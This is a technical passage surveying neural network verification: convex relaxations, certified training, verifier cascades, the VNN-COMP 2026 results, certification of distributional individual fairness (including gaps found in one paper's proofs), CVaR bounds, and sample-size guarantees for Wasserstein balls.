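The first two networks have a single hidden layer, where interval arithmetic gives the exact l and u, so the triangle result is the best possible with constraints that each involve only one s and one z. For the first network, the triangle relaxation leaves 97% of the images uncertified, although at least 80% are robust. The relaxation causes most of that gap. The comparison is harder to interpret for the third network, which has three hidden layers, because both methods used l and u from interval arithmetic, and tighter values would have helped the linear program.

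*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the limit while still treating one neuron at a time, by using constraints on the neuron's separate inputs instead of only their weighted sum s. For the first unit, one such constraint is z₁ ≤ 1 + x₂, which holds because x₁ is at most 1. For the second, one is z₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding the two gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2, which is the exact maximum. The barrier therefore applies only to constraints that use only s, so the name "single-neuron" is slightly misleading. A neuron may have exponentially many of these sharper constraints, so the algorithm adds only those that the current solution violates. In tests on standard benchmark networks, its fast version certified more than the best possible method restricted to triangles.

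Multi-neuron relaxations constrain several units together. In the example, the joint constraint z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2 is also exact. Finding all such constraints takes a lot of computation for large groups, so practical verifiers add a few at a time as cutting planes.

### Training a network to suit its verifier

Ordinary training does nothing to keep relaxations tight. It can leave a network with many unstable neurons whose relaxation errors all loosen the bound, even if no single real input produces all those errors at once. In tests by Raghunathan and colleagues, 75% of the hidden units switched between active and inactive near a typical image in the network trained for small gradients, compared with 20% in the one trained for low linear-programming bounds. The triangle relaxation is exact for units that don't switch, which is why it certified 78% of the images for the second network and 3% for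 the first.

Certified training replaces the loss on each training image with an upper bound on its worst-case loss. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries lower and upper bounds l and u through the network. It then computes the usual loss using the lower bound on the true class's score and the upper bound on every other class's score. Gradient descent changes the weights to reduce this loss.

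Training with tighter bounds often produces networks with lower certified accuracy than training with looser ones. Maleki and colleagues provide recent figures for small convolutional networks, with about 166,000 parameters for digits and 417,000 for CIFAR-10. CROWN-IBP combines interval bounds with linear bound propagation, DeepPoly is a form of linear bound propagation, and Dual-WK trains on the dual of the triangle program. Apart from clean accuracy, the figures in the table are the shares of test images that the second-order cone method certified at the training radius.

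| Bound used in training | Digits, 0.1 | Digits, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 88.3% | 71.7% | – | – |
| CROWN-IBP | 94.3% | 83.3% | 54.0% | 39.5% |
| DeepPoly | 94.7% | 82.3% | 59.5% | 36.5% |
| Dual-WK | 69.7% | 51.0% | 42.0% | 29.0% |

The interval-trained digit networks beat the Dual-WK ones by about 20 percentage points, although interval bounds are usually much looser on the same network. The mixed and linear methods do even better, so looseness alone isn't an advantage.

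Part of the explanation is probably that a tight bound can be hard to optimize with gradient descent. Linear bound propagation often sets α to 1 if u exceeds |l| and to 0 otherwise, because this makes the relaxed region smallest. Consider a neuron whose input ranges from −1 + t to 1 + t. At t = −0.01, α is 0 and the lower bound on the neuron's output is 0. At t = 0.01, α is 1 and the lower bound is −0.99. Changing a bias by 0.02 can therefore move the bound by almost 1, and the gradient on either side does not reflect this jump. The interval lower bound is 0 in both cases. Interval bounds also heavily penalize large weights and unstable neurons, so training with them can produce a network on which even loose bounds are fairly tight.

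That pressure reduces accuracy on unperturbed images. The CIFAR-10 networks classify only 42% to 59.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary network in the GloRo experiments. The network designs differ, so certified training may not account for the whole difference. For digits, Maleki and colleagues report clean accuracies of 97.7% to 99.0% for the first three methods and 82.0% for Dual-WK. They list the same clean accuracies for training at radii 0.1 and 0.3, which would be surprising for separately trained networks, so these figures are weak evidence of how the accuracy loss grows with the radius.

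The benefit can also disappear just outside the training radius. The CROWN-IBP digit network trained at 0.1 has a certified accuracy of 94.3% at that radius but only 8.0% at 0.15. An attack at 0.15 reduces its accuracy to 32.0%, so most of the drop is a real loss of robustness rather than the result of a loose bound.

### Using expensive bounds only where cheap ones fail

A proof from any sound verifier is valid, so an image needs to pass only one verifier to be certified. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues, 2026) runs a fast verifier first and passes only the images it fails to certify to the next. In the paper's main example, the linear program certified 14% of a set of digit images and the semidefinite program certified 22%. The cascade certified 36% and took 72 minutes, compared with 156 for the semidefinite program alone.

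Those percentages add up exactly, so the semidefinite program alone must have certified none of the images that the linear program did. Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues explain that the semidefinite solver failed to converge on some inputs. The gain in accuracy therefore comes from avoiding numerical failures, and a more reliable solver might remove it. The time saved is also more than skipping 14% of the images should save, unless those images were unusually slow. The paper's second technique can save time within a single image by adding the semidefinite constraints in stages and stopping as soon as they suffice.

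Maleki, Sadig and colleagues refined the idea in October with CORE, a method that applies it to each wrong class separately. If the linear program rules out eight of nine wrong classes, only the ninth goes on to the second-order cone program and, if necessary, to the semidefinite one. CORE also stops as soon as the last verifier fails on any class. The table shows results for the digit network trained for small gradients, again with pixel changes of up to 0.1.

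| Method | Certified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 12.3% | not reported |
| Second-order cone | 52.3% | 0.31 min |
| Semidefinite | 86.2% | 329 min |
| Cascade by image, cone then semidefinite | 86.2% | 92 min |
| CORE | 86.2% | 71 min |
| CORE with fewer semidefinite constraints | 86.2% | 45 min |

The second-order cone program is about a thousand times as fast as the semidefinite one and certifies four times as many images as the triangle relaxation. The savings from the cascades are harder to judge, because the 86% reduction in time is relative to a very slow baseline. Raghunathan and colleagues reported about 25 minutes per image for their semidefinite program in 2018, which is less than the fastest cascade takes here. Differences in software or settings may explain the gap.

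Maleki, Sadig and colleagues also compared the second-order cone method with α,β-CROWN, a leading complete verifier, on the networks trained for certification. The cone method usually certified slightly more. On the CROWN-IBP network at 0.1, for example, it certified 94.3% against 93.7%, a difference of two out of 300 images of digits. α,β-CROWN was limited to 120 seconds per property on an older graphics card with 12 GB of memory, and more time could change which method certifies more. At 0.15 it ran out of memory on two networks, while the cone method finished because its problem doesn't grow during the search.

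### Relaxations inside complete verifiers

A complete verifier can split the problem wherever a relaxation's bound is too loose, then apply the relaxation again to each piece. In the two-unit network, it can first split the inputs by whether the first unit is off or on. If the unit is off, the triangle bound falls to 2, which is below 2.5, so that case is proved. If it is on, the bound stays at 3, and the verifier must also split on the second unit. Both resulting cases have a bound of 2, so the proof is complete with three pieces. A tighter relaxation takes more computation per piece but may need far fewer pieces.

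*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how thirteen such tools compared in July 2026. α,β-CROWN, which uses cutting planes, splitting, and linear bound propagation on a graphics processor, came first. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second. It combines linear bounds, zonotopes (sets that track shared sources of variation) and exact integer programs. PyRAT, which relies mainly on zonotopes, came third.

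SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bound propagation with optimized slopes, without splitting. It came ninth, ahead of several tools that do split. Entering every benchmark probably helped its ranking, because some lower-ranked tools entered only about half of them.

The main track had 3,373 problems on 467 networks. They ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million.

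| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 |

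These are the sizes of the networks the organizers set, and they don't show how many properties the tools proved. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, and the organizers then rescale each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. A tool that solved one of the 18 VGG-16 problems would therefore get 100 if no other tool solved more. Parameter counts are also a poor measure of difficulty. A lattice network with 67 million parameters has only two inputs, so a verifier can split its input region in ways that are impossible for an image.

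Most image problems in such competitions concern small regions around given inputs. VNN-LIB 2.0, a new format for stating problems, can also describe several runs of one network, which a global certificate has to compare. The 2026 competition used it for two sets of 50 problems on variants of the collision-avoidance networks. The original networks have five inputs and 13,000 parameters.

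## Joining interval bounds to a Wasserstein ball

Interval bounds are loose, but they take little computation, so a program can compute them at many radii around every data point. This makes them suitable for the dual formula for a Wasserstein ball, which needs upper bounds at every radius. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (Wicker, Piratla and Weller, NeurIPS 2023) joins interval bounds to a Wasserstein ball for networks that predict such things as whether a person earns more than $50,000. It bounds unfairness instead of loss, and it searches for the worst case directly instead of using the dual. The direct search leaves two gaps in the proof, which the dual formula closes.

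### Similar answers for similar people

Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, requires a model to give similar predictions to similar people. Two people count as similar if they differ only in a protected attribute, such as gender, or in features correlated with it. A "fair distance" makes this precise, and designers can learn one from human experts or from data. Wicker and colleagues mostly use Mahalanobis distances,

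d_fair(x, x″) = √((x − x″)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − x″)),

where the matrix S sets how much a change in each direction counts. If S is diagonal with entries 4 and 0.25, a change of 2 in the first feature and a change of 0.5 in the second both have a fair distance of 1.

For a network output f and a similarity threshold ε, the fairness violation at x is

v(x) = max |f(x″) − f(x)| over all x″ with d_fair(x, x″) ≤ ε.

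A bound on v(x) for one applicant is a local certificate. The earlier global fairness programs bound v at every possible input, including implausible ones such as a three-year-old billionaire. Distributional individual fairness instead limits the average of v(x) under every distribution within Wasserstein distance ρ of the distribution of observed people. Yurochkin and colleagues introduced this condition in 2019, but they trained for it with attacks, which do not guarantee that a network satisfies it.

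Suppose f is the probability of approving a loan and the certified limit is 0.04. In any population within the ball, swapping each applicant for a similar person changes the approval probability by at most 4 percentage points on average. The network could meet this limit and still reverse its answer completely for 4% of applicants, as long as it treated everyone else exactly like their similar counterparts.

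The violation does not depend on the true label, so the ball only has to describe the inputs. The restriction to fixed class proportions, which limits certificates for classification loss, does not apply. A population with many more high earners can lie in the ball if its other features are close enough to the data.

### One box for both people

Wicker and colleagues first enclose the fair ball around x in a box. They prove that every x″ within fair distance ε of x satisfies

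|x″ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε√Sⱼⱼ for every feature j.

With the diagonal matrix above and ε = 0.1, the box extends 0.2 either side of x in the first feature and 0.05 in the second. Interval bound propagation gives lower and upper bounds on each class probability over the box. For example, if both scores of a two-class network lie between 0 and 1, each probability lies between 0.27 and 0.73, an interval of width 0.46.

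Both x and x″ lie in the box, so their outputs differ by at most the width of the interval. Computing the interval takes about two runs of the network. The global programs need two linked copies of the network to compare two unknown people, but here one box covers both.

For the distributional version, person i may first move a distance r to a new position and only then face comparison with someone similar. Let Hᵢ(r) be the interval width over the larger box xᵢⱼ ± (ε + r)√Sⱼⱼ. Wicker and colleagues propose as their certificate the solution of

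maximize (1/n) Σᵢ Hᵢ(rᵢ) subject to (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢᵖ ≤ ρᵖ.

The unknowns are now n distances instead of n positions in a space with many features.

One of their appendix proofs contains an extra factor of 2 because it measures how far the output can move from its value at the original xᵢ. Suppose there is one feature, with fair distance equal to ordinary distance, and f rises from −1 at x = −0.1 to 1 at x = 0.1 and is constant outside that range. If a person at 0 moves to −0.1 and is compared with someone at 0.1, their outputs differ by 2, although neither differs from the output at 0 by more than 1. A bound based on the change from the original output must therefore be doubled. The interval width is already 2, so it doesn't need the extra factor.

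The enlarged box is valid only if a move of ground distance r has a fair distance of at most r, a condition that Wicker and colleagues do not state. The triangle inequality then puts the second person within fair distance ε + r of the start. (At this step, their proof cites the theorem it is meant to prove, probably through a misprint.) The diagonal matrix above violates the condition. Moving 0.1 in the second feature has a fair distance of 0.2, and a similar person may differ by another 0.05 in that feature, for a total of 0.15, but the box for ε = 0.1 and r = 0.1 extends only 0.1. Extending each side by r, to ε√Sⱼⱼ + r, fixes this whenever a move of length r cannot change any feature by more than r, as with Euclidean distance.

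This matters for the experiments because of how S is chosen there. Wicker and colleagues fit a logistic regression that predicts gender from the other features, and set S = I − P, where P projects onto the direction the regression uses. This S has no inverse, so their formula for the fair distance is undefined. If one drops the inverse, the fair distance never exceeds the Euclidean distance and the condition holds. But people who differ only along the gender direction are then at fair distance 0, however much they differ, and no bounded box contains them all. If one keeps the box formula as printed, the box is narrowest in the features that best predict gender, where fairness requires it to be widest. The printed definitions therefore don't make clear which people count as similar in the reported figures, and one would have to check the released code to find out.

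### Why the bound grows with the radius

The box is larger than the fair ball it encloses. With ten equally weighted features, the ball fills 0.25% of the box's volume. A score that is the sum of those features can change √10 (about 3.2) times as much over the box as over the ball.

Interval widths also do not account for the two people being close to each other. Suppose again that fair distance equals ordinary distance, and let f(x) = x. The violation is then ε everywhere, so moving the data cannot increase it. But H(r) is 2(ε + r), because the interval allows the two people to be at opposite ends of the enlarged box. With ε = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, the default values Wicker and colleagues use, the bound is 0.3 and the true violation is 0.05. Tracking the difference between two runs, as Wang, Huang and Zhu do for output change, would avoid much of this excess.

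Wicker and colleagues also compute a lower bound by attacking the network inside the box. On a network with two layers of 16 neurons, the gap between the upper and lower bounds grew to almost a factor of ten as they raised ρ from 0.01 to 0.2. The real gap may be wider, because the corners of the box lie outside the fair ball. If an attack ends in a corner, it ends at a person who doesn't count as similar, and its result can exceed the true violation. The lower bound is therefore valid only for the box, not for the fair distance.

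### Results on census data

The main tests use US census data to predict income above $50,000, employment, and health insurance coverage. Gender is the protected attribute, and each network has two layers of 256 units. The simplest training method just removes gender from the inputs. SenSR, the earlier method of Yurochkin and colleagues, trains against attacks. The other three each add a penalty to the usual loss, based on the interval width at the data, the lower bound over the Wasserstein ball, or the upper bound over the ball. The table gives the results for income, with bounds averaged over 1,000 people from the test set. For the observed shifts, which are samples from other places or years, the table shows the highest average width.

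| Training | Accuracy | Width at the data | Highest width under an observed shift | Bound over the ball, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender removed | 82.0% | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| SenSR | 78.2% | 0.895 | 0.931 | 0.995 |
| Penalty on width at the data | 77.1% | 0.076 | 0.092 | 0.130 |
| Penalty on lower bound | 76.3% | 0.035 | 0.051 | 0.095 |
| Penalty on upper bound | 72.5% | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.042 |

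The bound falls from 1.000 to 0.042, and accuracy falls by 9.5 percentage points. The other tasks show the same pattern. For employment, the bound falls from 0.999 to 0.067 and accuracy from 80.9% to 72.4%. For insurance coverage, the bound falls from 1.000 to 0.071 and accuracy from 72.1% to 68.1%.

Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so a bound of 1.000 gives no information about whether the first network is unfair. Interval bounds are usually very loose on networks that weren't trained for them, so some of the improvement comes from a tighter bound and some from a fairer network. The table doesn't show how much comes from each.

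A network that gave everyone the same answer would have a perfect bound of 0, so the last network's loss of accuracy may mean that it distinguishes less between people. In Wicker and colleagues' results on the income task, the gap between men and women in the share of positive predictions fell from 0.074 with ordinary training to 0.000 with the penalty on the upper bound. The gap in error rates, known as equalized odds, rose from 0.027 to 0.094. Identical answers for everyone would make both gaps zero, so the network still distinguishes between people. The rise in the second gap also means that a better certificate for individual fairness can accompany worse treatment of one group by another standard.

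The method is much faster than the global programs. Wicker and colleagues trained networks of up to 4,096 neurons in under an hour on a laptop with the penalty on the lower bound, which they describe as their slowest method. With the penalty on the width at the data, training never took more than five minutes. The integer program of Benussi and colleagues took hours for a few dozen neurons, but it guaranteed fairness at every input, not just on average near the data. The new bounds loosen steadily as networks get wider, which Wicker and colleagues attribute to interval propagation, not to less fair networks.

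They also compared the certificate with differences between US states. They trained networks on data from California, measured the Wasserstein distances between pairs of states, and set ρ to the upper quartile of those distances, which was about 0.15 for employment and 0.4 for insurance coverage. The upper bounds stayed above the average widths computed for other states, and were closest to them for the networks with distributional training. Differences between 2015 and 2021 were smaller than those between states. Because ρ is the upper quartile, about a quarter of the pairs of states are further apart than the certified radius, and the certificate does not cover those shifts even if the measured widths stay below the bounds.

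### Moving whole people understates the worst case

Wicker and colleagues do not discuss the two gaps in their proof, but both can be checked by hand. The first is that the proof leaves out distributions that split a person's weight, which a Wasserstein ball also contains. Their maximization gives each person a single distance rᵢ, so all of a person's weight has to move together. Their first proof assumes this by considering only distributions of n equally weighted people.

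In the earlier two-point example, ρ = 0.25, p = 1, and Hᵢ jumps from 0 to 1 at a distance of 1 for the first point and 4 for the second. The method therefore gives 0, but the true worst case is 0.25, because half of the first point's weight can move a distance of 1.

Their second proof is meant to cover all distributions. It defines δᵢ as the furthest distance that any weight from person i travels, and concludes that Σᵢ δᵢᵖ is at most ρᵖ. But the calculation only shows that the Wasserstein distance is at most (Σᵢ δᵢᵖ)^(1/p), and the proof needs the reverse inequality. That inequality fails in the example, where the Wasserstein distance is 0.25 but δ₁ is 1. Kuhn and colleagues note that for general losses every distribution with n atoms can fall strictly short of the worst case, so no proof could show that the two problems are always equal.

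However, the shortfall is small for a large sample. Gao and Kleywegt's result on n + 1 atoms, applied to the functions Hᵢ, gives a worst case that splits at most one person, between a nearer distance a and a further distance b. Moving that whole person to distance a uses less of the budget, so it is allowed, and it lowers the average by at most (H(b) − H(a))/n. Widths of probability intervals lie between 0 and 1, so this difference is at most 1/n, and the maximum over whole people is at most 1/n below the maximum with splitting.

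For the 1,000 people in the main tests, the shortfall is at most 0.001, so if 0.042 is the exact maximum for the income network, 0.043 is a valid bound. For a sample of 50 people, the limit on the shortfall would be 0.02, which is large compared with 0.043. Balls of order ∞ have no shortfall, because every person's data can move the full distance ρ.

The Shapley-Folkman theorem gives almost the same result. By this theorem, any point in the sum of the convex hulls of n sets in d dimensions is a sum of one point from each hull, with all but at most d of those points in the original sets. *Frank-Wolfe meets Shapley-Folkman* (2024) reviews bounds of this type on the gap between an optimization problem and its dual. For a sum of n terms, the bounds depend on the number of constraints and on how far each term is from convex, but not on n, so for an average they shrink in proportion to 1/n. With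 a single budget, each person contributes two numbers, a width and a cost, so applying the theorem directly allows up to two split people and a shortfall of up to 2/n. *Bounding Duality Gap for Separable Problems with Linear Constraints* (2014) notes that a version adapted to optimization gives a slightly better bound than the original theorem.

### Gradient ascent can stop too low

The 1/n allowance covers only the exact maximum over whole people. The second gap is that the search may not find this maximum. Wicker and colleagues call the maximization quasi-convex because each Hᵢ rises with rᵢ. They then rely on theorems guaranteeing that subgradient methods, a form of gradient ascent for functions with kinks, converge to the best value.

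For a maximization, those theorems need a quasi-concave objective, meaning that the points where it exceeds any given value form a convex set. A rising function of one variable has this property, but a sum of such functions of different variables may not. For example, with two people, ρ = 0.5 and p = 1, the constraint is r₁ + r₂ ≤ 1. Let H₁(r) = 0.4r, and let H₂ stay at 0 until r = 0.5 and then rise linearly to 1 at r = 1. If ascent starts at r₁ = r₂ = 0.4, the second person's slope is zero, so ascent gives the whole budget to the first. It stops at r = (1, 0) with an average of 0.2, whereas giving the whole budget to the second person yields 0.5.

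Flat stretches like the one in H₂ arise naturally in ReLU networks because a hidden unit that is off around a person's record adds nothing to the width until the box grows large enough to switch it on.

Wicker and colleagues tested their ascent on 15 combinations of training method and task. In six of them, it ended up to 0.033 below the value they had computed as the true maximum. They consider such errors tolerable because the values average about 0.3. That may be reasonable for an estimate, but a certificate that is too low by 0.033 is false.

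The reference values are also doubtful. Wicker and colleagues say they come from trying all combinations of 500 possible distances for 50 people. There are about 10¹³⁵ such combinations, too many to try, so the program must have worked in some other way. In the other nine tests, ascent ended up to 0.113 above the supposed maximum. Either the reference was not the maximum or the ascent exceeded its budget.

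### The repair

The dual formula needs neither whole people nor a successful ascent. For any λ ≥ 0, the quantity

λρᵖ + (1/n) Σᵢ sup over r ≥ 0 of [Hᵢ(r) − λrᵖ]

is an upper bound on the average violation under every distribution in the ball, including those that split people's weight. The proof is the one for the easy half of the duality theorem. In the example where ascent stopped at 0.2, every λ between 0.4 and 1 gives exactly 0.5.

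Each supremum now involves a single number r, so a program can bound it on a grid. Since Hᵢ never falls as r grows, between two neighbouring grid points g and g′ the expression is at most

Hᵢ(g′) − λgᵖ.

The program takes the largest of these values. Beyond the last grid point R, it uses 1 − λRᵖ, because no width exceeds 1. For p = 1, this rounding adds at most λ times the grid spacing if R is at least 1/λ. In the two-point example with ρ = 0.25, a grid with spacing 0.1 gives 0.30 at λ = 1 and 0.28 at λ = 1.11. The true worst case is 0.25.

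For 1,000 people and 500 grid points, the program needs half a million interval calculations, or about a million runs of the network. This is modest computation for a network with two layers of 256 units. The widths do not depend on λ, so the program can reuse them while it searches for the λ that gives the lowest bound.

The repair also works for ordinary loss, with a local loss bound in place of Hᵢ. An example is the network with four hidden units from the first section, with the single data point (1, 0) labelled 1, ρ = 0.1 and p = 1. Interval bounds prove a margin of at least 12(1 − 2r) within distance r, and the margin is never negative. The loss within distance r is therefore at most log(1 + e^(−12(1 − 2r))) up to r = 0.5 and at most log 2 beyond that. Setting λ = 2 log 2 gives a certificate of about 0.139. This is twice the true worst case of 0.069, but much smaller than the two Lipschitz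 certificates for the same point, which are 2.2 and 3.2. Moving the whole point by 0.1 would have given a value below 0.0001, which is less than the true worst case and so not a valid bound.

Even with the two gaps closed, the box still has to contain everyone who counts as similar under the fair distance, and a claim about the population the sample was drawn from still has to allow for sampling error.

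### Fixing the mean and covariance instead

A relaxation can also certify a network over a set of distributions that is not a Wasserstein ball. *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) bounds the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) over all input distributions with a given mean and covariance. CVaR is the average over the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 20%, so it gives more weight to rare but severe failures, which an ordinary average can hide.

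A semidefinite program searches for a quadratic function of the input that is at least as large as the harmful output at every input. The worst-case CVaR of a quadratic function depends only on the mean and covariance, and a second semidefinite program computes it. Because the output never exceeds the quadratic function, this value is an upper bound on the output's CVaR. Kishida notes that the condition on the network is essentially the same as in earlier work by Fazlyab and colleagues on bounded sets of inputs, so checking it takes no more computation than before.

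A single ReLU shows how this works. Let the input x have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the harmful output be ReLU(x). For every x,

ReLU(x) ≤ 0.75 + (x + 0.5)²/5.

The squared term is never negative, so its average over the worst 20% of cases is at most its overall average divided by 0.2. The overall average is (1 + 0.25)/5 = 0.25, so the bound is 0.75 + 0.25/0.2 = 2. This bound is exact because a distribution with weight 0.2 at 2 and 0.8 at −0.5 has the required mean and variance, and its worst 20% of outputs are all 2.

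A set of this kind and a Wasserstein ball can each contain distributions that the other excludes. Suppose half the data are at 0 and half at 10, so the mean is 5 and the variance is 25. A distribution with 100/101 of its weight at 4.5 and 1/101 at 55 has the same mean and variance, so it is in Kishida's set but not in a small Wasserstein ball around the data. If every data point instead increases by 0.001, the mean changes and the shifted data fall outside Kishida's set, although they are in any Wasserstein ball of radius 0.001 or more. The guarantee therefore suits cases where the mean and covariance are well known but the shape of the distribution is not.

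The certified regions are large because they must cover heavy-tailed distributions. Kishida proves that, when the mean is zero and the region's shape is fixed by the covariance, her method gives the same ellipsoid as an older method of Fazlyab and colleagues based on Chebyshev's inequality. In two dimensions, if up to 10% of inputs may fall outside the ellipsoid, it extends about 4.5 standard deviations from the mean in every direction. For a normal distribution, 2.1 standard deviations would contain 90% of the inputs.

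Kishida's classification test used 8-by-8-pixel images of handwritten digits and a network with one hidden layer of 32 units, so the matrix in the semidefinite program has only 97 rows. She generated inputs from six types of distribution, each with the same mean and covariance as the images of the digit 6, and measured how far the score for 6 exceeded the highest other score.

| Distribution | Share classified as 6 | Average margin of the worst 20% |
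|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 100% | 6.45 |
| Normal | 100% | 4.28 |
| Power law | 97.3% | 3.94 |
| Lognormal | 98.6% | 3.87 |
| Weibull | 98.5% | 3.83 |
| Student's t | 94.3% | −0.09 |

The negative value for Student's t is a problem if the certificate was meant to keep this average positive for every distribution with the given mean and covariance. Sampling may explain it, because a heavy-tailed sample can have a covariance far from the prescribed one. Another possible explanation is the condition itself, which, as printed, multiplies pairs of score differences. The product is positive both when the digit 6 scores higher than two other digits and when it scores lower than both, so a certificate for that condition would not guarantee the right class.

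## Which radius, and how much data

A distributional certificate covers every distribution within distance ρ of the observed sample. Users care more about the distribution that produced the sample, and most about the one the model will be used on. Extending the certificate to the first of these requires an additional condition, and extending it to the second requires another.

| Claim | What it needs |
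|---|---|
| The loss is at most B for every distribution within ρ of the sample | A sound upper bound from the dual formula |
| The same for every distribution within ρ of the true one, P | Also independent draws from P and an allowance for sampling error |
| The loss is at most B in use | Also that the distribution in use lies within ρ of P |

No calculation on old data can show that the condition in the last row holds. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) guarantees protection only if the test distribution is in the ball. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists the radius among its assumptions, along with a certified Lipschitz bound and an unchanged rule linking inputs to labels.

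### Why the ball cannot simply contain the truth

One way to reach P is to make the ball so large that it contains P. If P lies within r of the sample and the distribution in use lies within s of P, the triangle inequality puts the latter within r + s of the sample. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, writes out the r that follows from a theorem of Fournier and Guillin. For data with d coordinates and light tails, and for large enough n, P lies within

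r = (log(c₁/β) / (c₂n))^(1/max(d, 2))

of the sample with probability at least 1 − β. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on d and on the tails.

For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, n^(−1/d) is about 0.99, ignoring constants. A thousand times as many images would reduce it to 0.98, and halving the original value would take about 10²³⁶ times as many images as the original 60,000.

A volume calculation shows that better constants would not help much. Suppose the 784 pixel values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and distance is the largest change to any pixel. The images within 0.49 of a given image fill at most 0.98⁷⁸⁴ of the space, so 60,000 such neighbourhoods cover less than 1% of it. At least 99% of the weight therefore has to move further than 0.49, and the order-1 distance between P and the sample is at least 0.485. A single grey image with every pixel at 0.5 approximates P almost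 as well as the sample does, because every image lies within 0.5 of it. The usual benchmark radius, 8/255, is only 0.031. Real images vary in far fewer independent ways than random pixels, so the distance between P and the sample probably shrinks faster as the sample grows, but a certificate would need a proven bound on how much faster.

### Radii that shrink like 1/√n

The ball only has to contain some distribution whose average loss is at least as high as the average under P; it doesn't have to contain P itself. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) uses this to replace the n^(−1/d) radius with one of order 1/√n.

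The result requires P to satisfy a transportation-information inequality: the Wasserstein distance from any Q to P must be at most √(τ·KL), where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of Q from P and τ is a constant. For order 1, every distribution on a set of diameter D satisfies this with τ = 2D². For one fixed loss with Lipschitz constant L, it follows that, with probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵗ,

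true mean loss ≤ observed mean loss + L√(τt/n).

If pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and distance is again the largest pixel change, then D = 1 and τ = 2. For 60,000 images and 95% confidence, t is about 3 and the square root is 0.01. The right side is then the straight-line certificate at ρ = 0.01, which therefore bounds the true mean loss. The number of pixels affects this bound only through L.

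However, a trained network's loss is not fixed in advance, because its weights depend on the data. Gao therefore also proves bounds that hold for a family of models at once. For a family with k parameters, the radius is of order √(k/n), up to logarithms, and the bounds include a small remainder. With a million parameters and 60,000 images, √(k/n) is about 4, which is four times the diameter of the pixel space. A finer argument removes the dependence on dimension in some cases, including certain linear and kernel models.

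Sinha and colleagues' bound has the same weakness. It covers the worst case around P for all weights and radii at once, but it adds a term that also grows like √(k/n), multiplied by constants that depend on the size of the weight space and how fast the loss changes with the weights. They acknowledge that the bound may be too large for security-critical applications.

*Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, 2023) removes the remainder and also covers distribution shifts. In its theorem for order 2, a certificate of radius ρ around the sample also bounds the loss for every distribution whose squared distance from P is at most ρ(ρ − ρₙ), where ρₙ is of order 1/√n. If ρ = 0.1 and ρₙ = 0.02, the certificate covers a radius of about 0.089 around P. The triangle inequality would give no guarantee here, because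 P may lie much further than 0.1 from the sample.

The radius must also stay below a critical value, beyond which an adversary can move all the data to the inputs where some model in the family has its highest loss. The bound for that model is then its maximum loss. The theorem assumes twice-differentiable losses, which excludes ReLU networks. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) extends the result to continuous losses, including those of ReLU networks, and to general transport costs.

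The constants in Le and Malick's theorem are explicit but large. The theorem requires n > 16(α + β)²/ρ_crit², where ρ_crit is the critical radius and α and β grow as λ_low, a lower bound on the best multiplier, shrinks. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, no move can raise it by more than 1, so λ_low is at most 2/ρ_crit. At 95% confidence, α + β is then at least 56.6ρ_crit, so n must exceed about 51,000 even for a single fixed loss. For a parametric family, α also grows with the square root of the number of parameters. Le and Malick say the constants could be sharpened, and they leave finding an efficient way to choose ρ to future work.

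### A fixed network and a fixed λ

Most of this difficulty disappears when someone certifies a finished network on fresh data. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, and fix both the network and λ before drawing the sample. The easy half of the duality theorem also holds with P at the centre, so every Q within ρ of P satisfies

E[ℓ(z)] under Q ≤ λρᵖ + E[φ(z)] under P,

where φ(z) is the supremum of the penalized loss for data point z. Only the last average is unknown. Since φ(z) is at least ℓ(z) and at most the highest loss, it also lies between 0 and 1. Each φ(zᵢ) depends on its own data point and nothing else, so the n values are independent. Hoeffding's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − α,

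E[φ(z)] ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ φ(zᵢ) + √(log(1/α)/(2n)).

For n = 1,000 and 95% confidence, the added term is √(3.00/2,000), or 0.039. It does not depend on the number of pixels or parameters, and the bound holds for every ρ at once because it depends on the sample only through φ. A verifier's upper bounds on φ(zᵢ) work equally well if the program caps them at 1.

For example, the GloRo Net for CIFAR-10 was shown earlier to be at least 48.4% accurate within order-1 distance 0.0141 of the test images. That guarantee corresponds to λ = 1/0.141, where 0.141 is the certified radius, with φ equal to 0 for images certified at that radius and at most 1 for the rest. The benchmark fixed the radius in advance, so λ does not depend on the test images. With 10,000 images the added term is 0.012, which lowers the guarantee to 47.2% for every distribution within 0.0141 of the one the test images were drawn from.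 This assumes that nobody used the test images to choose or tune the network.

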